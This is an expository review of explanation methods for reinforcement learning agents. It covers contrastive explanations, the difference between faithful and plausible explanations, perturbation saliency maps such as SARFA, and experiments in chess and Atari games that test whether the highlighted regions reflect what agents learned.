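# Contrastive and feature-based explanations of reinforcement learning agents: what they reveal and where they mislead

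## What is there to explain about a reinforcement learning agent, and when is an explanation faithful?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. After it acts, it receives a number, the reward, that scores the result, and it adjusts its behaviour to get high scores more often. It is never shown the right answer. Such agents have mastered board games and video games and have learned to control nuclear fusion experiments, but they do not explain their decisions. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, ask whether an operator who cannot understand such an agent's decisions should trust it with a reactor.

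Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to give the reasons for an agent's actions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers and notes that the field has no consensus on how to classify them. Part of the difficulty is that "explain the agent" can mean several things, and a good answer to one request can be a bad answer to another.

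### A robot, a puddle and a sign

A hypothetical cleaning robot moves on a three-by-three grid of floor tiles with a pillar on the middle tile. It starts on the bottom middle tile and has to reach a charging dock on the top right one. On days when there is a puddle on the bottom right tile, the caretaker puts up a wet-floor sign. The robot's sensors detect which tile it is on and whether the sign is up, but they can't detect water.

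The *state* is the situation as the agent observes it, here the tile and the sign. An *action* is a move to a neighbouring tile. The *reward* is the number that follows each action: −1 for every move, a further −4 for rolling into the puddle, and +10 on arrival at the dock. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The *return* is the sum of future rewards, usually with later ones discounted:

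G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, nothing is discounted. The short way, to the right, takes three moves and returns 7 on a dry floor and 3 on a wet one. The long way, left and around the pillar, takes five moves and returns 5 in any weather. (With γ = 0.9 the two dry-floor figures become 5.39 and 2.47, because the dock's ten points arrive later on the long way and so shrink more.)

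A *Q-value* is the return to expect from taking a given action now and following the policy afterwards. After enough wet and dry days, a well-trained robot on its starting tile has these:

| Sign | Q-value of left | Q-value of right | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 3 | Left |
| Down | 5 | 7 | Right |

Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, learns the numbers through repeated small corrections. Suppose that early in training the estimate for going right, with no sign up, is 3. The robot goes right, loses a point for the move, and lands on a tile whose best current estimate is 8. This move suggests a value of −1 + 8 = 7, so with a step size of one half, the estimate moves halfway there, from 3 to 5.

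A table can hold the values for nine tiles, but a video game screen has far too many states, so a neural network replaces the table. It takes the state as input and outputs one estimate per action. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known design, the deep Q-network, in which training adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared gap between its estimate and a target like the 7 above. After training, the agent decides only by comparing the Q-values and taking the action with the highest one, called the *greedy action*.

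Some other agents have a network that outputs the probability of each action directly, often with a second network that estimates returns and is used to train the first. These estimates shape the policy during training but don't select the action, which matters when an explanation cites them as the reason for it.

### Why it acted, what came of it, what it predicted

It is a wet day, the sign is up, and the robot turns left. How much did the sign matter?

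Beechey and colleagues separate three things a person might want to know about: the agent's behaviour, the outcome, and the prediction of that outcome. The sign determines the robot's behaviour, because without it the robot would turn right. It also improves the outcome, since the robot earned 5 with the sign and would have rolled through the puddle for 3 without it. But it lowers the prediction, because the network's best estimate is 5 with the sign up and would have been 7 with it down. A chart of "feature importance" that does not name its target could therefore show the sign's contribution as either +2 or −2.

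Beechey and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that crosses a city by following road signs, each with an arrow and a distance. At the first junction the arrow points right and the car turns right. The arrow explains the turn but doesn't affect the length of the trip, because the route to the left is just as short. The car ignores the printed distance, but an onlooker could use it to predict how the trip will go. Beechey and colleagues argue that earlier work with Shapley values, a formula for dividing credit among inputs, often confused explanations of behavior, outcomes and predictions, and never explained outcomes.

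### Rather than what?

Even the question "why did it turn left?" is incomplete, because it doesn't specify what the agent might have done instead. The psychologist Hilton held that "one does not explain events per se", but explains why something happened in this case and not in a contrasting one. Miller's survey of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), made this idea central to the field. On this view, every "why" question contrasts what happened, the *fact*, with an alternative the questioner has in mind, the *foil*, even if the foil is unstated.

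In the survey's example, Elizabeth opens a door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door shut, but it is useless if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well. Under the philosopher Lipton's Difference Condition, an explanation must cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the case where the foil did not occur. By that rule, "because it wants to reach the dock" fails to explain the robot's left turn, since the way to the right also leads to the dock, but the four-point penalty behind the sign does explain it.

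Not everyone accepts that all explanations are contrastive. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, recounts the philosopher Temple's objection that "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?", an ordinary question about a compound fact. Lipton replied that the compound question demands full accounts of both P and not-Q, which is more than the questioner wants. Van Bouwel and Weber objected instead that some people ask out of curiosity how a thing came about, with no foil (the alternative Q) in mind. This objection seems more serious for agents. A user surprised by a move has a foil, the move they expected, but an inspector who wants to know everything that went into a decision may have none, and a contrast would leave out whatever the fact and the foil share.

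Miller also distinguishes an imaginary foil from one that really happened. In "Why did the agent go left rather than right?", going right is an imagined alternative on the same occasion. "Why did it go left today, when it went right yesterday?" compares two real occasions, and the answer is a difference between the two days.

For an agent, the foil can be another action, plan or policy, and the size of the foil determines what information an answer needs. If the foil is a single action, two Q-values are enough, such as 5 for left and 3 for right.

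Explaining why an agent did not follow a different plan takes more than the Q-value of that plan's first action. Suppose the robot is on the bottom left tile with the sign up. It goes up, which has a Q-value of 6. A bystander asks why it does not go along the bottom and up the right-hand side, which is also four moves. That plan runs through the puddle and returns 2, but its first move, to the right, has a Q-value of 4. A Q-value assumes that the agent follows its own policy after the first move, and here the policy would turn the robot back and send it the long way. The 4 is therefore not the value of the plan the bystander asked about.

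Some questions make sense only about a whole policy. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, imagine a music recommender that works well except that it plays *The Final Countdown* for a tenth of all requests. The habit needs explaining, rather than any single choice of the song, because the song itself is fine. The foil is a recommender without the habit. They propose expressing such a habit as a number computed from the policy, so that one can ask why the number is high. Pooling three earlier surveys, they counted 105 papers on explaining single actions, 192 on whole policies and only 11 on a particular run of steps.

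### Faithful, plausible, accurate

Nothing in the robot registers water. A visitor who watches it go around the puddle and says that it saw the water and avoided it is therefore wrong, although the explanation is sensible and most people would accept it.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, wrote about language software, but their two terms also fit the visitor's mistake. An explanation is *plausible* when people find it convincing and *faithful* when it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. Either can occur without the other. They argue that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who relies on software that predicts reoffending and believes the reasons printed next to the score. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in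 NLP*, cite experiments in which unfaithful explanations concealed a model's reliance on race or gender.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot establish that it is faithful, because they would not need the explanation if they already knew how the model worked. Showing that users perform better with the explanation does not establish this either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their results would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

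Some claims about an agent can be checked by running it. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) counts a claim as directly verifiable when there is a concrete input on which running the model shows whether the claim is true. "With the sign down, the robot would have gone right" is such a claim, because we can change only the sign in the input and run the policy. The visitor's theory fails the same kind of test, since the robot turns left on a dry floor with a sign and drives into a puddle without one. Each test covers only one edit in one state, and it settles nothing if the edit produces an impossible situation. A pass shows that the sign makes the difference, but not how the network gets from the sign to a 3.

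Explanations that score or select parts of the input can be put through many tests that are more elaborate, and these tests disagree. Suppose the caretaker always puts up two signs, and the network has learned to treat either as enough. An explanation names only the first sign. If we hide the second sign, the robot still turns left, so the named sign is sufficient and the explanation does well. If we hide the first sign instead, the robot also turns left, so the named sign is not necessary and the explanation does badly. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examined these two tests and a third, and proved that any two of the three can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that "faithful" is an incompletely specified requirement, so whoever runs a test has to decide what the explanation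 is supposed to mean and justify that choice by how people will use the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg had already abandoned a yes-or-no verdict. Because an explanation simplifies the model, the two will always differ on some inputs, so it is more useful to ask how faithful the explanation is, for which model and over which inputs.

A faithful explanation may rest on an inaccurate forecast. An *accurate forecast* is a predicted consequence that matches what the policy then brings about. Suppose the caretaker mops up the puddle but forgets to take down the sign. The robot turns left because its network estimates the return from going right at 3, when going right would now bring 7. "It turned left because its network estimated a return of only 3 on the right" explains the decision faithfully, even though the estimate is wrong. Conversely, an engineer with a good simulator can forecast precisely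 what each turn would lead to, but an explanation based on that forecast would not be faithful, because the forecast played no part in the robot's choice.

Real agents do act on false forecasts. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) trained two agents to play blackjack, one of them badly by using only a small, fixed set of past hands. They recorded the future states that contributed to each agent's Q-values and compared these records with simulated play. The comparison showed that the badly trained agent gave too much weight to going bust after drawing another card, so it stopped drawing too early. For someone repairing that agent, the false forecast is the most useful thing an explanation could reveal.

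In a subtler case, from *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), people who watched an agent play a game of cities and forts remarked that it seemed afraid of the damage it might do to itself on some future map. The researchers traced this "paranoia" to the training algorithm, SARSA. The agent explores by making some moves at random as it learns, so its estimates include the harm from its own future mistakes. Those estimates become too pessimistic once the agent stops exploring.

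### Before training or after

Three families of methods are used to explain agents like these. Feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to an output. A saliency map shows these scores as highlights over an image or a game board. Reward decomposition splits the reward into named types, such as travel time and water damage, and learns a separate Q-value for each. Contrastive explanation compares the agent's choice with an alternative, called a foil. It may describe how their consequences differ or what change in the state would have changed the choice.

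These methods also differ in when the work has to start. Most feature attribution is post-hoc, meaning that someone probes the agent after it has been trained. Reward decomposition is built in, because the designers must name the reward types before the agent starts to learn. Some contrastive methods are post-hoc and others are built in.

After-the-fact methods work on agents that weren't designed to be explained, which is a great advantage, but they can easily produce an explanation unrelated to the agent's decision. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, warn of this in systems that learn from examples of people explaining actions and then generate similar explanations for an agent. Building the explanation into the agent does not guarantee faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg say that a claim that a method is "inherently interpretable"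 should be tested like any other. Their example is attention, a mechanism by which a network weights parts of its input. Researchers had treated these weights as an explanation until experiments cast doubt on that.

Some information, though, is lost by the time training ends. On the bottom left tile, with no sign up, both routes round the pillar return 6, so the tile's value is 6 whichever route the robot learned. Yau and colleagues used a small example of this sort to prove that, when several policies are equally good, Q-values are not enough to reliably recover the future the agent expected. Running the finished agent in a simulator shows how it behaves now, but the blackjack player's behaviour differed from the expectations it had learned. Yau and colleagues therefore record those expectations while the agent trains.

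## How does a saliency map decide which parts of the input mattered?

To test whether a cleaning robot's left turn depended on a wet-floor sign, we can hide the sign from the input and run the robot's policy again. Many saliency maps for reinforcement learning agents are made by repeating this test for every part of the input and scoring how much the output changes, without looking inside the agent. Different choices about how to hide each part and which change in the output to count can produce very different maps of the same action.

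### Alter, query, score

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) describes the general method. The method starts with the actual state s and alters one feature f, such as a square on a chessboard or a pixel on a screen, to get a new state s′. In chess, it removes the piece from the square. The agent then computes Q-values for s′, and the difference between the old and new Q-values is used to compute a score S[f]. The feature is restored before the next one is altered. A removed piece cannot move, so some moves are legal in only one of the two positions, and the method compares only the moves that are legal in both.

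On a video game screen there is no piece to take off. Early work on image classifiers covered part of the picture with a gray square, but a gray square is itself something to see. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, remark that it might make a classifier more confident that it is looking at an elephant. They blur a small spot instead:

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

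Here I is the current frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is strongest at pixel (i, j) and fades out around it. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. If the masked area contains the ball in Pong, the blur leaves the agent less certain where the ball is.

In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) measure the saliency of whole objects because they found maps of single pixels hard to read. Their software slides a small picture of each kind of object across the screen to find matches. It then removes one object at a time, such as a ghost or a cherry, by painting over it with the background colour.

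### What counts as a change?

The agents that Greydanus and colleagues studied have two outputs. An "actor" gives the probability of each action, and a "critic" estimates the return. Each gets its own map:

S_π = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²  and  S_V = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

I′ is the frame with the blur. π(I) is a list of raw scores called logits, one per action, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. The double bars mean adding up the squared changes in these scores over all the actions. V is the critic's estimate. Since the critic does not pick the action, a bright spot on its map does not explain why the agent chose a move.

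Iyer and colleagues use the Q-value of the chosen action, â, and nothing else:

S = Q(s, â) − Q(s′, â)

This score is positive when an object raises the return the agent expects from its move and negative when the object lowers it. That is useful, but it describes the agent's forecast more than its choice. For example, hiding the sign from the robot raises the Q-value of right from 3 to 7 but leaves that of left at 5. The sign therefore scores zero, although it is the only reason the robot turned left.

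Gradient maps use the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel, ∂Q(s, a)/∂s, instead of altered copies of the input. This derivative measures how steeply the Q-value would rise or fall if that pixel changed slightly. Greydanus and colleagues grant that gradients are quick to compute and have a clear mathematical meaning, but object that these small changes may not add up to anything that could appear in the game, which makes the maps hard to interpret. Gradients also require a differentiable network, which some strong game programs lack. Other methods pass relevance backwards from the output through the network, layer by layer. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses one of these methods to track what agents attend to during training, and describes most earlier use of saliency maps on reinforcement learning agents as exploratory.

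### SARFA, step by step

Puri and colleagues begin with a chess position in which White moves a bishop to b6, where it attacks Black's rook and queen at once. A white knight on a4 protects the bishop, so the move works. White's queen, on d1, plays no part in this move. But White is much worse off without a queen, so removing it lowers the value of the state and of every move in it, and both older methods highlight it. Removing a black pawn on c6 raises the Q-value of a different bishop move, to b4. That changes the policy, so the method of Greydanus and colleagues highlights the pawn as well.

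SARFA, short for Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution, is meant to leave out both pieces. It starts by turning the Q-values into shares that add up to one. The share of the chosen action is

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

where the sum runs over all actions. The drop in this share when the feature disappears is

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

If a feature adds the same amount to every Q-value, the shares don't change, so Δp is zero. This is why the white queen gets no saliency. Puri and colleagues call this property *specificity*.

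The other property, *relevance*, is supposed to deal with the pawn. For this, SARFA sets the chosen action aside and computes shares among the remaining ones:

R(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′), with a and a′ running over every action except â

It compares these shares before and after the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

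D = Σ R(s′, a) ln [R(s′, a) / R(s, a)]

D is zero if the rivals keep their shares and grows as they shift. The formula K = 1/(1 + D) converts it into a similarity between 0 and 1. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two parts,

S[f] = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

which is small whenever either part is small.

In an invented example, an agent has three actions with Q-values (2, 1, 1) and takes the first, whose share is 0.576. Removing feature f lowers only the chosen action's Q-value, giving (1, 1, 1). The share falls to 0.333, so Δp is 0.243. The two rivals are still equal, so D = 0, K = 1, and the score is 0.39. Removing g lowers every Q-value by one, to (1, 0, 0), so the share stays at 0.576 and the score is 0. Removing h raises only one rival's Q-value, giving (2, 3, 1). The share falls to 0.245, so Δp is 0.331. The split between the rivals changes from even to 0.88 and 0.12, so D = 0.328,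 K = 0.753, and the score is 0.46.

| Feature removed | Q-values afterwards | Greydanus and colleagues, policy | Greydanus and colleagues, value | Iyer and colleagues | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.39 |
| g | 1, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| h | 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.46 |

(For the two Greydanus columns, the Q-values stand in for the logits and the highest Q-value for the value of the state.)

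SARFA handles g better. The older policy formula gives g three times the score of f, even though removing g would not change any action probability. The formula of Iyer and colleagues does not distinguish f from g.

### Is the rival move irrelevant?

Feature h has the same role as the pawn on c6. Its presence does nothing for the chosen action and only makes a rival action worse. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA)*, a web page about the method, that the pawn is not relevant because removing it lowers the share of the bishop's move to b6 only by making the move to b4 better. By that rule h should score close to zero, but it gets the highest score.

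This is because SARFA's formula depends only on the differences between Q-values. Lowering the chosen action's Q-value by one point gives (1, 1, 1), and raising both rivals' Q-values by one point gives (2, 2, 2), so the shares and the scores are identical. Only K can penalise a feature for affecting the rivals, and it changes only when their Q-values change relative to one another. If there is just one rival, its share among "the others" is always 1, so K never changes. SARFA therefore gives the robot's sign a score of 0.86, though the sign affects only the value of going right.

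With two alternative actions that start equally likely, D cannot exceed ln 2, so K never falls below 0.59. With thirty equally likely alternatives, K can fall to 0.23. The penalty can therefore be much larger in chess, which has many legal moves. In the example from *Explain Your Move*, the map leaves the pawn out.

SARFA's relevance rule probably should not discard the pawn. The pawn is a good answer to the contrastive question "why b6 rather than b4?", because b4 would be a stronger move without it. The rule discards the kind of fact that such a question calls for, which makes sense only if the user wants to know what makes the chosen move work, regardless of the alternatives. Both kinds of explanation are reasonable to want, but a single map cannot provide both, and SARFA's score mixes them in proportions that depend on the number of alternative moves.

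The proportions also depend on the units of the reward. If we multiply every Q-value in the example by ten, the greedy action stays the same in every state, but f now scores 0.80 and h 0.74, which reverses their order.

Naming the foil would remove the ambiguity. If the foil is the second action, the first action's Q-value starts out 1 higher than the foil's. Removing f makes the two equal, removing g leaves the difference unchanged, and removing h puts the first action 1 below the second, so h matters most. If the foil is the third action, h does not matter.

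### Positions that never arise

All these scores depend on how the agent responds to an altered state. Researchers disagree about how much of a problem this is in board games. Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, considers games well suited to such tests, because a position with one piece removed is usually still valid, whereas a picture of a cat with its head removed is just a damaged picture. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) rejects perturbation for chess, arguing that nobody knows how to change a board while staying "close" to the original. Both have a point, since a position without White's queen is legal but very different from the original.

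Removing pieces from a chessboard can leave an illegal position. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, removes pieces in many combinations to explain how the chess program Stockfish evaluates a position, rather than why it chooses a move. If the resulting position is illegal, his software gives the turn to the other side, and if that doesn't help, it counts the position as a draw. Part of such an explanation then comes from this convention rather than from Stockfish. The method can still produce surprising results. In one position, a white pawn on f4 counts in Black's favour because it blocks a checkmate that White could otherwise give in several of the positions with pieces removed.

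Puri and colleagues also note that removing pieces cannot reveal the importance of an empty square or an open file, which often decides a chess move. They add that SARFA alters one feature at a time, so if the robot treats either of two signs as enough, both score zero.

### Forty players and fifteen puzzles

In the main human test of SARFA, Puri and colleagues showed fifteen chess puzzles, each with one correct move, to forty players rated between 1600 and 2000, roughly the level of a good club player. Each puzzle came either without a saliency map or with a map from one of the three methods.

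| | No map | SARFA | Greydanus and colleagues | Iyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 56.67% | 72.41% | 40.84% | 24.60% |
| Average time | 77.53 s | 67.02 s | 70.95 s | 102.26 s |

SARFA helped, but the two older maps gave worse results than no map. The paper's text describes the maps of Iyer and colleagues as "marginally better" than no map, but its table shows less than half the accuracy and times 25 seconds longer. The introduction reports gains of nearly 25% in accuracy and 31% in time over existing approaches, which don't match the table either. In the table, SARFA leads the older maps by 32 and 48 percentage points in accuracy and saves 6% and 34% of the time. The table gives no margins of error. SARFA's advantage is large enough that it may well be real, but the exact sizes are not reliable.

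Even if every number is right, the study measures only how well the maps work as hints. The software computes each map for the move the engine chose, which in these puzzles should be the solution. A player who sees the knight, the enemy rook and the enemy queen highlighted knows where to look. A teacher could draw an equally helpful map without knowing anything about the engine. As Jacovi and Goldberg warn, better user performance therefore does not establish faithfulness.

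Puri and colleagues also built a set of 100 chess puzzles. Three experts, all rated above 2200, marked the pieces that mattered for the correct move in each puzzle, and a majority vote settled each case. SARFA's scores matched these marks better than the older methods' scores did, with an area under the curve of 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Chess Saliency Dataset* (2020), the page presenting the puzzles, describes this as a comparison with "what experts actually pay attention to".

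Comparing the map with the experts' marks tests its plausibility, because the experts explained the move rather than the engine's reason for choosing it. If an engine found the right move for a peculiar reason, a faithful map would show that reason, disagree with the experts and score poorly, just when a user would need it most. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) make the same objection in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. Puri and colleagues also rely on human judgement to support the formula itself, by showing that the harmonic mean fits the experts' marks better than an ordinary average, a geometric mean or a minimum.

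The agreement is still some evidence that the map picks out pieces the engine relies on. SARFA computes its scores from the engine's own Q-values, and in a puzzle with a single winning idea, any program that calculates that idea has to depend on the same pieces. But this also means that the map reflects the position as much as it reflects the engine.

Puri and colleagues write that they set out to understand AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing, but their chess studies used Stockfish 10, which was not a reinforcement learning agent. It searched through future positions and judged them by a heuristic formula. (Stockfish has since replaced its hand-written evaluation with neural networks, as Pálsson notes.) SARFA needs only Q-values, so it can be applied to either kind of program, and the paper includes some maps for LeelaZero, a program trained by reinforcement learning. But the numerical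 results on players and experts all concern Stockfish.

### Guessing Ms. Pac-Man's next move

Iyer and colleagues tested how well people could predict an agent's moves, which is a different skill from solving a puzzle. They showed forty people from the University of Pittsburgh short clips of an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man, each stopping just before an important move. Half the participants then saw three screenshots from the end of the clip, and the other half saw object saliency maps of the same three frames. Everyone then guessed where Pac-Man would go.

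The map group was right 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, not a significant difference. Iyer and colleagues take this as a sign that both kinds of picture are valuable, since the map group did as well without seeing the walls or what the objects were. A less generous reading is that the maps didn't help people predict the agent's next move any better than they could have guessed it from the game. The experiment can't show which reading is right, because nobody saw the map and the screenshot together.

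One of the ten clips shows how the maps might help. Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or carry on down towards some pellets. Of the people with screenshots, 75% expected the left turn, and nearly all of them mentioned the cherry. They assumed the agent would choose as they would have. Of the people with maps, 60% predicted that Pac-Man would go down, and it did. On another clip, though, the screenshot group did significantly better.

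In a separate task, the participants judged whether a set of maps belonged to the clip they had just watched. They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half to 65.5% in the second, so unfamiliarity probably caused some of the difficulty.

### Checking the maps against the network

Faithfulness can be tested more directly without human participants. Huber and colleagues trained deep Q-networks on four Atari games and compared five perturbation methods on 1,000 states from each game. In one check, they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. A map that reflects what the network learned should change drastically. Randomizing the output layer changed the maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method rather little, even though that layer has the most direct influence on the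 action. Covering spots in black instead of blurring them made hardly any difference, but scoring only the chosen action instead of all actions together largely fixed the problem, so the fault was in the scoring formula.

Their other test begins with a fully masked screen and uncovers the pixels in the map's order of importance. If the map is right, the agent's output for its original action should recover quickly. Huber and colleagues measured this for both the Q-value and the *advantage*, which is the action's value minus the value of the state as a whole. With a black mask, SARFA did best on the advantage in three of the four games. The other methods regularly highlighted the score display, but none of the SARFA maps they looked at did. This fits the way SARFA treats feature g, because the score is a good indicator of how well the game is going but gives no reason to prefer one joystick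 move to another.

When Huber and colleagues masked the screen with random noise instead of black, SARFA lost its lead. In Pac-Man, its advantage score was 1.7 with black masking, compared with 0.06 for a random map, but −0.74 with noise, compared with −0.22 for the random map. Switching SARFA's own perturbation from black patches to noisy ones restored its performance on the noise test but ruined it on the black one. Each map therefore described the agent's sensitivity to one kind of perturbation. Huber and colleagues conclude that researchers have to decide which kind is meaningful for their purpose.

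Pálsson measured a piece's importance by how much removing it changed the results of whole games. He trained a program in the style of AlphaZero to play Breakthrough, a board game in which the first player to get a piece to the far row wins. He then removed the piece that a saliency map ranked highest and let the program play on against itself. From evenly balanced positions, the side to move normally won 51% of games. One method ranked pieces by removing them one at a time, and without its top-ranked piece the side to move won only 31%, the biggest drop for any of the seven methods. Without the top-ranked piece from a simple gradient map, it won 49%, so removing that piece made little difference. But one-at-a-time removal came last in another test, which measured whether a method gave weight to the piece that would win the game four half-moves later.

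The clearest success for saliency maps comes from an experiment with a known answer. In three games, Greydanus and colleagues added a few pixels encoding an expert agent's move to the top of the screen. They trained some agents with these hints and others with random values in the same place. All the agents played at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching. The maps distinguished them in all three games, because only the agents trained with real hints attended to the extra pixels. Thirty-one students watched one agent of each kind play Breakout and judged which had the more robust strategy. The share who picked the agent trained without real hints rose from 35.5% before they saw the maps to 58.1% after.

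A planted hint is easy to interpret because it sits in its own corner of the screen and has only one possible use. Most highlights fall on objects such as a ball or a wall of bricks, which an agent could use in many ways. Blurring an object doesn't show how the agent uses it, so Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, changed the game itself. A lack of highlighting is ambiguous too. Greydanus and colleagues found that their Pong agent paid almost no attention to the ball while lining up a winning shot. But they blur only the latest frame, and the agent remembers earlier ones, so it may have known where the ball was going without using the latest frame.

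## Does a highlighted region show what the agent has learned?

A saliency map shows which pixels affect an agent's output, but people who look at one usually also want to know what the agent has learned, for instance whether a Breakout agent has learned to aim the ball at gaps in the wall of bricks. They have to infer this from the highlighted region, and for years researchers mostly did so by eye.

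### Forty-six claims, three tests

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers for claims about agents that were based on saliency maps, and found 46 in 11 papers. All 46 relied on the assumption that a bright region showed what the agent was focusing on. Forty (87%) also explained the agent's behaviour by inferring from the map what the network might have learned. Only three came with a further experiment.

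Some of the explanations are hard to test. In the racing game Enduro, an agent's saliency shifted from the other cars to the mileage counter shortly before it reached its target, and the researchers wrote that the agent "celebrates in advance". In Seaquest, a submarine game, another agent shot at a diver that its saliency map highlighted, supposedly because it had "misunderstood" the diver as an enemy. It is unclear what observation could disprove that explanation.

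The three tested claims held up rather well. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent was memorising positions, so they placed an extra pellet beside a route it had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet and repeated its old moves. When they inverted the triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders, the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. In the third case, visualisations of a Seaquest agent suggested that it had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low, and in further games suffocation was the main cause of death. Three cases are very few, though, and researchers may be less likely to publish hunches that fail.

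### Writing a claim that can fail

Atrey and colleagues propose a template for such claims:

{concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

For the Breakout agent, X is the bricks, R is the ability to identify a partly finished tunnel through them, and B is moving the paddle to send the ball there. With the claim written this way, an experimenter can predict how altering the bricks should affect the map and the agent's play.

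How the experimenter alters the screen matters. A video game keeps a hidden list of variables, such as the position of the ball and which bricks are left, and draws each screen from that list. Blurring a patch changes the picture after the game has drawn it. No state of the game would produce the blurred picture, so the network's output for it may mean very little. Changing the variables and letting the game redraw the screen avoids this problem. The experimenter can also let the game continue from the altered state and watch what the agent does next.

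Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change. A *distortion* changes only the pixels. A *semantics-preserving* intervention changes the game state but keeps the concept under study, as when the experimenter reflects a symmetrical board. A *fat-hand* intervention also changes the concept, for instance by teleporting the player to a new position, so nobody can tell which change caused the result. Commercial Atari games do not expose their variables, so the team used ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which every variable is adjustable.

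### The tunnel, the score and the enemies

The study trained agents for two games with A2C, a 2016 algorithm, and a 2015 image-processing network design. For each case it made three kinds of map, based on blurring, removing whole objects, and gradients.

A tunnel in Breakout lets the ball get behind the wall and knock out the top rows, and "the agent digs tunnels" is one of the best-known explanations of any game-playing agent. In the team's starting frame, the tunnel was brightly highlighted. If the highlighting marks the tunnel itself, it should hardly change when the whole wall, including the tunnel, shifts sideways. But the highlighting dimmed when the wall moved left and brightened when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, the team also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern still did not return. They conclude that the brightness depended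 heavily on location.

This shows that the highlight was not a general marker for tunnels. It doesn't rule out that the agent aimed at them, because the experiment measured the highlight's brightness and not where the ball went. The experiment also relies on the assumption that an agent that has learned a concept will treat it the same way everywhere. An agent that always digs on the right may still have learned the narrower skill of aiming at tunnels on the right.

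The second game, Amidar, is similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often highlighted as brightly as the player's figure, which is odd because a person would not need the score to decide where to go. But Amidar is deterministic, so an agent could use the score to look up its next move. The team changed only the displayed score. They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. They ran 50 samples and followed the first 1,000 steps of each game.

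The tampering changed the total reward in all four conditions, typically because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score display followed nearly the same course as before. For the object-removal maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but the table in its appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Even if they are significant, these correlations are weak, since the largest accounts for less than 8% of the variation. Some of the correlation may also be an artefact, because the team froze the reward and set the saliency to zero whenever an agent died.

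The agent did depend on the score display, however, and a reader could have correctly guessed from the score map that tampering with the display would hurt its play. The map did not show which kinds of tampering would hurt, or by how much. It measures the agent's response to removing the score from a single frame, and all four conditions still had a score to remove.

In the third case, enemies on the Amidar saliency maps seemed to light up as they came near the player. The team recorded the enemies' distance from the player and their saliency over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then moved the enemies closer or farther away. If nearness causes saliency, the correlations between distance and saliency should be clearly negative.

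| Enemy | Object maps, ordinary play | Object maps, enemy moved | Blur maps, ordinary play | Blur maps, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

(The −0.298 is almost certainly a misprint for −0.0298, the value that fits the p-value of 0.35 printed beside it.)

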